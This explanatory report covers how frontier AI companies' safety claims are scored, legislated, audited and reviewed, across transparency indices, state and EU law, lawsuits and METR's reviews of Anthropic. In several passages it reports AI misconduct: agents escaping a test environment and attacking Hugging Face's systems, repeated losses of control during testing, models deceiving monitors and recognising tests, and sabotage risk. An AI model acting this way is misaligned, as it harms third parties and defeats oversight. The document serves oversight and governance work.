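Each indicator has notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, so the top score is 100.

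Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted transparency reports. The researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. They used AI agents to help with the search and reviewed everything the agents found.

In 2023 the researchers sent each company its scores so that it could contest them. In 2025 they also worked with companies to clarify their practices and improve their disclosures, so a company could gain points by publishing something new during the assessment.

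Unlike the OECD, the researchers judge whether a disclosure is specific enough. They are also independent of the companies in most respects. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but the scores were already final. He stopped working on the project, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

### The December 2025 results

The average score was just under 41, and the companies fell into three groups.

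| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* states that these two share no information about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce those risks. xAI had published a safety framework by then, so its disclosures were presumably not specific enough to earn the points.

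Anthropic satisfied nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, and some that OpenAI did not, although a reader would expect the opposite from their answers to question 1c. The results differ because Anthropic had published the information elsewhere and the index's researchers looked for it, whereas the OECD published whatever each company chose to write in its answer.

Most companies published tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

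### Why the largest developers scored in the middle

The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five were in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one.

This is plausible because disclosure can be risky. Details of training data may help a competitor or someone suing over copyright, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company that already scores well above xAI may see little benefit in taking that risk to match IBM's score.

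But the researchers did not test the explanation, and some of their results do not fit it well. DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored in the middle, though neither belongs to the association. Meta let its score fall by 29 points in a year, which suggests it was not very worried about its rank. In its summary, Stanford HAI attributes the scores mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, rather than to shared incentives.

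### Comparing scores over time

The average has risen and fallen sharply, but the researchers changed their methods between editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own searches for six |

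Much of the improvement in 2024 came from asking companies to submit reports. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators. Many companies may have been willing to disclose this information earlier if someone had asked.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones, so a company that disclosed the same information could have lost points. The group of companies also changed, but that cannot explain the whole fall, because the six companies in both editions (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI) lost an average of 15.5 points.

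Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points, the most of any company. Anthropic also did not submit a report in 2025, but it lost only five points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into the process.

Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Comparing individual disclosures like this is more reliable than comparing averages, because it does not depend on how strict the researchers were that year. The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026.

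### Whether ranking puts pressure on companies

Organisations that answered the Hiroshima questionnaire strongly opposed any ranking of the reports. They argued that ranking would penalise honesty and discourage participation. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected to it.

The argument about honesty is a good reason not to rank companies by how safe they claim to be. Suppose one developer reports that testers got past its safeguards in 12 of 100 attempts, and another conceals a worse result. A ranking based on reported safety would put the second developer first. The Foundation Model Transparency Index instead gives points for disclosing a result, good or bad, so only the honest developer would gain a point.

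The argument about participation is also weaker against the index, because companies are scored even if they refuse to take part. Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports in 2025 and still received scores. The index therefore avoids the EITI's problem of members leaving, but a company can still accept a low score, as xAI and Midjourney did.

The 2024 results suggest that asking for information and publishing the scores can get companies to disclose more, but the 2025 results suggest that these gains may not last. A poor rank hurts a company only if someone important to it notices, and the researchers have no control over contracts or investment.

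Customers may have more influence. The three companies with the highest scores all sell mainly to businesses, which often need documentation before they buy. But this pattern is based on very few companies, and Amazon, which the researchers also classed as business-focused, scored in the middle group. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could consider the Hiroshima reports when awarding contracts. That would give companies a stronger reason to report, but also to exaggerate, so buyers would need a way to check the answers.

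### A high score is not a finding of safety

The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well while describing dangerous practices. It could earn the point for one indicator by disclosing its risk thresholds, even if they were so high that its model would never reach them. It could earn the point for another by measuring and disclosing how well its safeguards work, even if they usually failed.

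Most of the indicators also have little to do with severe risks. Ten cover the model's risks and the measures against them, while others concern water use, the organisation chart and the cost of training. All count equally, so a company could gain as much by disclosing its water use as by naming the outside experts who tested its model.

Transparency and safety can even conflict. A company gets a point for releasing its model weights. This lets independent researchers study the model closely, but it also lets other people remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. For a model with dangerous abilities, withholding the weights and losing the point could be safer.

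A low score is not proof of danger either, since a careful company may simply publish very little.

### What it would take to catch a false answer

The OECD could start by using its existing power to request private supporting information. Each year it could choose some answers at random, ask for the records behind them and contact any outside testers the company named. It would need staff who could understand the records, and someone with clear authority to remove a company that gave false answers. It should also save a copy of every linked page on the day a company submits its report.

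Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of their reports an outsider has audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditor found. Readers could then tell which claims had been audited. But if the company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have the same incentive that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat.

The index has a similar weakness, even though outsiders score it. The scorers judge whether a disclosure answers the question, so a company could earn the point with a false answer that is specific and convincing. To detect a false answer, the scorers would have to compare it with records that someone else holds. Such records probably exist for some indicators but not for others.

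| What the company discloses | Possible outside check |
|---|---|
| Which outside experts tested the model before release | The experts' dated records |
| Computing power used in training | The cloud provider's records, unless the developer owns the data centre |
| Its largest government contracts | Public procurement records |
| What it paid for licensed training data | The publishers it paid |
| How well its safeguards work | A repeat of the test, if the company releases the code and prompts |
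| How often it enforces its rules against misuse | No obvious outside record |

Some of these checks would take little effort. For example, the researchers could ask a testing organisation to confirm that it had examined a model, and when. Others need the cooperation of businesses, such as cloud providers and publishers, that may have promised the developer confidentiality. For the last row, a checker would have to inspect the developer's logs.

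## Laws that penalise companies for breaking their published safety rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that require AI companies to publish the safety frameworks they write, follow them and tell the truth about them. In California, a large developer can now face a penalty of up to $1 million for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, whereas a company that gives a false answer to the Hiroshima questionnaire risks little more than removal from a web page.

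Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons before the developer releases it. The developer then releases a model without this testing. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have broken a promise but would face no penalty. The release would violate California's law, even though the state does not require outside testing. If the developer had not promised outside testing in its framework, it could have released the same model without breaking any rule.

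Under these laws, legislators don't have to choose technical tests that might be obsolete within a year, and a company can hardly complain that its own rules are unworkable. But these laws also let the company decide how much it is legally required to do.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Smaller developers must not lie about their models' risks, but the state cannot fine them under SB 53 if they do.

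The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

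A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law doesn't specify what those approaches must be. For example, a developer must describe how it defines its thresholds, but may set them as high as it likes.

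A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. It must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker rule up to a month after the company adopted it. If the company released a model during that month, the state might have to argue in court over which version applied. The law also doesn't require a marked-up version showing what changed, and companies' own descriptions of their revisions have often left changes out.

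SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later compare it with the published version, but the law does not require anyone to do so routinely.

The ban on false statements is broader than the rest of the law. It covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview as well as a system card. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt. A company makes a false statement if it says it tested a model for two weeks when the testing lasted three days. A promise to test its next model for two weeks is harder to call false, because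 the company may have meant it at the time. But if that promise is in the company's framework, the company breaks the law by not doing the tests.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, causing $5 million of damage but hurting nobody, SB 53 probably would not require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer in this way. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish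 only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

Employees may know about violations that no outsider could detect. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them if they talk to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report.

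Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model working against its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release (Fortune, 2026).

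Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies. He summarised its requirements as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

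The argument was about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which gives the drafter a reason to be precise. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. If a court accepted ambiguity as a defence, companies would have a reason to leave their rules unclear.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its ban on misleading statements. The three laws differ mainly in timing, penalties and supervision.

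| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration and fees | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
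| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, a phrase missing from SB 53. It also sets up an office, funded by the large developers, within the state's financial regulator. The office can write further rules and may consider requiring more information, such as an account of what happened after an incident. New York could therefore make vague frameworks more specific without passing another law, if the office uses this power.

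New York's legislators originally wanted a tougher RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

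Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year to examine whether it has followed its framework and the law's other publishing rules. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety and be allowed to see all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

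The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the rules and the reason for it, and assess the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. The state's officials also receive a redacted copy, so they may have to rely on the auditor for the parts the company considers most sensitive.

Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Gujarat had the same arrangement, and auditors there passed many plants that were breaking the law. Illinois does not assign auditors or require anyone to repeat their work.

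The audit also tests compliance rather than safety. If a company promises "appropriate" testing before release in its framework, an auditor can confirm that the company did some testing it described as appropriate. The audit doesn't cover the separate section on incident reports, so an auditor doesn't have to look for incidents that the company failed to report.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply whether or not a company has promised anything, and the Act presumes that they cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

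The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

Signatories write a safety framework, as in California, but they must also send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also send the Office a report on each covered model, normally before it goes on sale in Europe, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. Every signatory must consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a company can't leave one out because the results are unfavourable. The public sees less than the Office does, because signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

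Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine these developers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the American penalties. The Commission can also fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete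 or misleading information. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code, although it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. A company that left the code would still have the same duties and would lose a convenient way of showing compliance. Azerbaijan and Chevron lost much less when they left the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative.

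### How deception law reaches voluntary statements

Older consumer laws can apply to safety claims that no AI law requires. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. No law required Snapchat to promise that users' messages would disappear, but in 2014 it settled FTC charges that the promise was misleading because recipients had several easy ways to save the messages.

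The FTC opened a new inquiry into OpenAI and other AI developers in the summer of 2026. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* on 2 October that the inquiry seemed likely to escalate. Later that month, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is not an accusation, but it gives the FTC a legal right to see the records behind a system card, which the card's readers don't have.

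Even a successful case might cost a company little at first. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He had said in September that his team was looking closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

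The case concerns an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state argues that OpenAI had assured the public it monitored such tests closely and ran them in secure environments, and that these statements were misleading because the company did not follow its own policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

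The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The older laws have some advantages for the state. They don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident or on what OpenAI wrote in its framework. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court may find many violations where a company has misled many people, and 400 violations would add up to $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business conduct that breaks other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case.

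The complaint also shows how hard it is to verify a company's account, even with a subpoena. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, the company then refused to give details of all the incidents, and supplied mainly public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarised this part of the case as an accusation of stonewalling. The Hugging Face attack was easier to establish because the victim had noticed it and had its own records.

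### Whether penalties teach companies to promise less

Penalties for broken promises could make companies promise less. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to four weeks of outside testing before each release, and another's commits it to "appropriate" testing. Both test for three weeks. Only the first has broken the law, although both did the same work and the first told the public more. The first company's lawyers would probably advise it to adopt the second's wording.

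The frameworks support part of this argument, because they are often vague and some have become vaguer since SB 53 took effect. In June 2026, for example, xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying, which could have led to a fine if breached, with a general statement that would be very hard to violate.

But companies were weakening their frameworks before they faced any penalty. Anthropic released the second version of its framework in October 2024, before anyone had proposed SB 53, and OpenAI released its second version in April 2025, five months before the bill became law. In Zhu's comparison, the large majority of commitments changed in those revisions became weaker, much as they did in Anthropic's version 3.0, which came out after SB 53 took effect. xAI also removed its specific thresholds for cyberattacks in August 2025. Competition, or the discovery that an early promise was impractical,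 could explain these changes as well as fear of the law could. A better test would compare developers covered by the law with similar ones outside it, but there are too few frontier developers for that to be very informative.

A company with billions of dollars in revenue is unlikely to rewrite its safety policy to avoid a $1 million fine, although it may worry more about the publicity and the lawsuit. Larger fines would give it a stronger reason to keep its promises, but also to make them vague.

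Companies may try to avoid this choice by keeping two documents, a cautious one for the law and a more ambitious one for the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate legal frameworks. Keeping two documents may protect companies less than they expect, because SB 53 defines a framework as the developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the document is called. A court could therefore decide that the ambitious version counts as a framework too. A false statement of fact in either document could also break the law.

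The objection is weaker against the ban on false statements than against the duty to follow a framework. A company can avoid a promise by removing it from its framework, but it must still publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a major model. It could make the summary vague, but if it gives a number, it has a reason to check that the number is right.

Companies also have less incentive to weaken their promises where someone else sets the minimum. A European developer that deletes a commitment from its framework must still reduce severe risks under the AI Act and convince the AI Office that it has done so. In all three American states, by contrast, a company may weaken its framework as much as it likes if the new version covers the required topics and the company publishes it with a justification. New York's office could narrow that freedom from January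 2027 by ruling on how much detail the words "in detail" require.

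## Outside assessment of frontier AI companies

Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but outsiders already examine some frontier AI companies by agreement. They may test a model, review the developer's risk report, or audit the company's practices. Companies tend to call all of this independent evaluation, although each kind needs different access and supports different conclusions.

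### Testing, reviewing and auditing

An outsider can test a model with little more than API access, which lets them send the model tasks and read its answers. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better test might have revealed the ability.

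When METR (2026) assessed the next version, Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days of API access. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

| Kind of work | Access it needs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
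| Testing a model | A connection to the model, ideally with its safeguards switched off | That this version can do particular things | Whether it can do more, and what the company's other models can do |
| Reviewing a risk report | The full text, supporting documents and answers from staff | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Auditing practices | Logs, decision records, staff interviews and freedom to choose what to examine | Whether the company did what it said | Well-hidden fraud |

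If a developer claims to monitor every AI agent working inside the company, a reviewer could ask how the monitoring works and judge whether the answer makes sense. An auditor could check the logs from ten randomly chosen days for gaps. Testing the model would not help verify the claim.

### The 2026 auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for such audits. Many of the contributors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI systems. They know the problems well, but their employers could gain business if companies adopt the plan.

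Auditors would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models and data or tampering with them, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The plan covers the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might correctly conclude that a chatbot has strong safeguards, but the company might also be running a more dangerous model internally with weaker ones. Or thieves might copy the chatbot's weights from a badly protected server and run it without safeguards.

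Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access and some private information about one system | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the inner workings of key models, samples of logs, decision records, interviews | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
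| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, relevant records and staff | Extremely sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates are estimates from January 2026, and those for the higher levels assume heavy investment soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues guessed, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

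The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for checking voluntary reports. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so a false statement in a system card could easily go undetected. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and would rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the model being audited is the one customers use. These checks could reveal that a company had published only its best results.

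An audit can also go out of date within days, since a developer may give a model new tools or relax a filter. Under the plan, the auditor would state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse if they changed. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and their fees could not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues recognise that an auditor might still be lenient with a company to win more work. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay the auditor instead, but do not choose among them. They wanted progress on this question by the end of 2026.

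### One review in detail

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how an outside review of this kind works.

METR saw the complete report, a draft of an internal critique, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used public evidence and its own tests of the model. All the private evidence METR lists came from documents or answers that Anthropic supplied.

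Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have a downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it said Anthropic could safely release part of one passage. METR did not judge whether the report should have included other facts that Anthropic shared privately.

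METR agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It had two major objections to the reasoning:

- Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them. Models that recognise tests weaken the evidence from those tests, because they may behave differently in ordinary use.
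- Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model, so the same review could not have given as much reassurance then.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's draft review. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

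The review does not state whether anyone paid METR. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, which it did once, when METR reworded a minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could also veto publication, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto.

### An error that the first review missed

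In the staff survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five first gave answers suggesting that it might. After contacting the five, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers.

One of them had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from Anthropic while reviewing another of the company's reports, on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) called the miscounted answer a significant problem with that report's evidence and expected Anthropic to correct it.

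The survey's answer options were too coarse, which makes a miscount of one matter more. The most sceptical option was that success was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at zero would have given the same answer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests.

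METR found these problems because it could question Anthropic's staff, which ordinary readers cannot do. But it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Someone with the 16 original answers and the later messages could have found the miscount in March. Brundage and colleagues had classified METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report as one of the first level 1 audits. The survey shows how such a review can repeat a company's mistake.

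### Closer access and more redactions

METR later had much closer access to Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks from August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, such as training data and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

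METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic no longer needed to approve METR's main conclusions about risk, but could still remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

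Even with those redactions, the public learned that the unredacted text METR read called it plausible that AI had more than doubled the pace of Anthropic's research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In August Anthropic had publicly said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the unredacted text.

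METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, whereas human rights groups in the Global Network Initiative cannot publish one about a member's assessment. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement of evidence they could not see.

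The terms differ from one project to the next:

- In a review that METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions.
- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could withdraw at any point. They saw the draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.
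- After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI without payment. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation excluded earlier episodes during training and OpenAI's own efforts to fix the problem, so it could not establish whether those repairs had worked.

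### Government testing out of public view

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

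The public knows very little about how the framework operates. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose its workings. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in its plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration regularly blocks releases using unspecified criteria.

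Under the American framework, the public cannot tell how thoroughly government testers verify companies' claims. A released model may have passed a hard test, an easy one or none. A delay is just as hard to interpret, since officials could have found a danger or had a political reason. The testing may still be thorough. Brundage and colleagues report that earlier tests by British and American government institutes found safety problems, which developers fixed before release.

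Some secrecy is necessary, partly because publishing a test can help developers prepare for it. But the UK's AI Security Institute publishes a fair amount about its methods and findings, so governments can disclose more than the United States does under its framework.

### Evaluators inside companies, or government examiners

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

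Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would put evaluators inside frontier companies, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", accusing AI companies of shaping regulation to suit themselves.

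SE Gyges (2026) made a different criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges also objected to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

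METR's November reports weaken part of this criticism, since METR published conclusions that Anthropic's public report had not made clear. The reports do not address the concern about authority, but Amodei's proposed law could if it gave evaluators a right to enter and stay. Removing the personal ties would be harder, because many of the people who understand these systems know each other.

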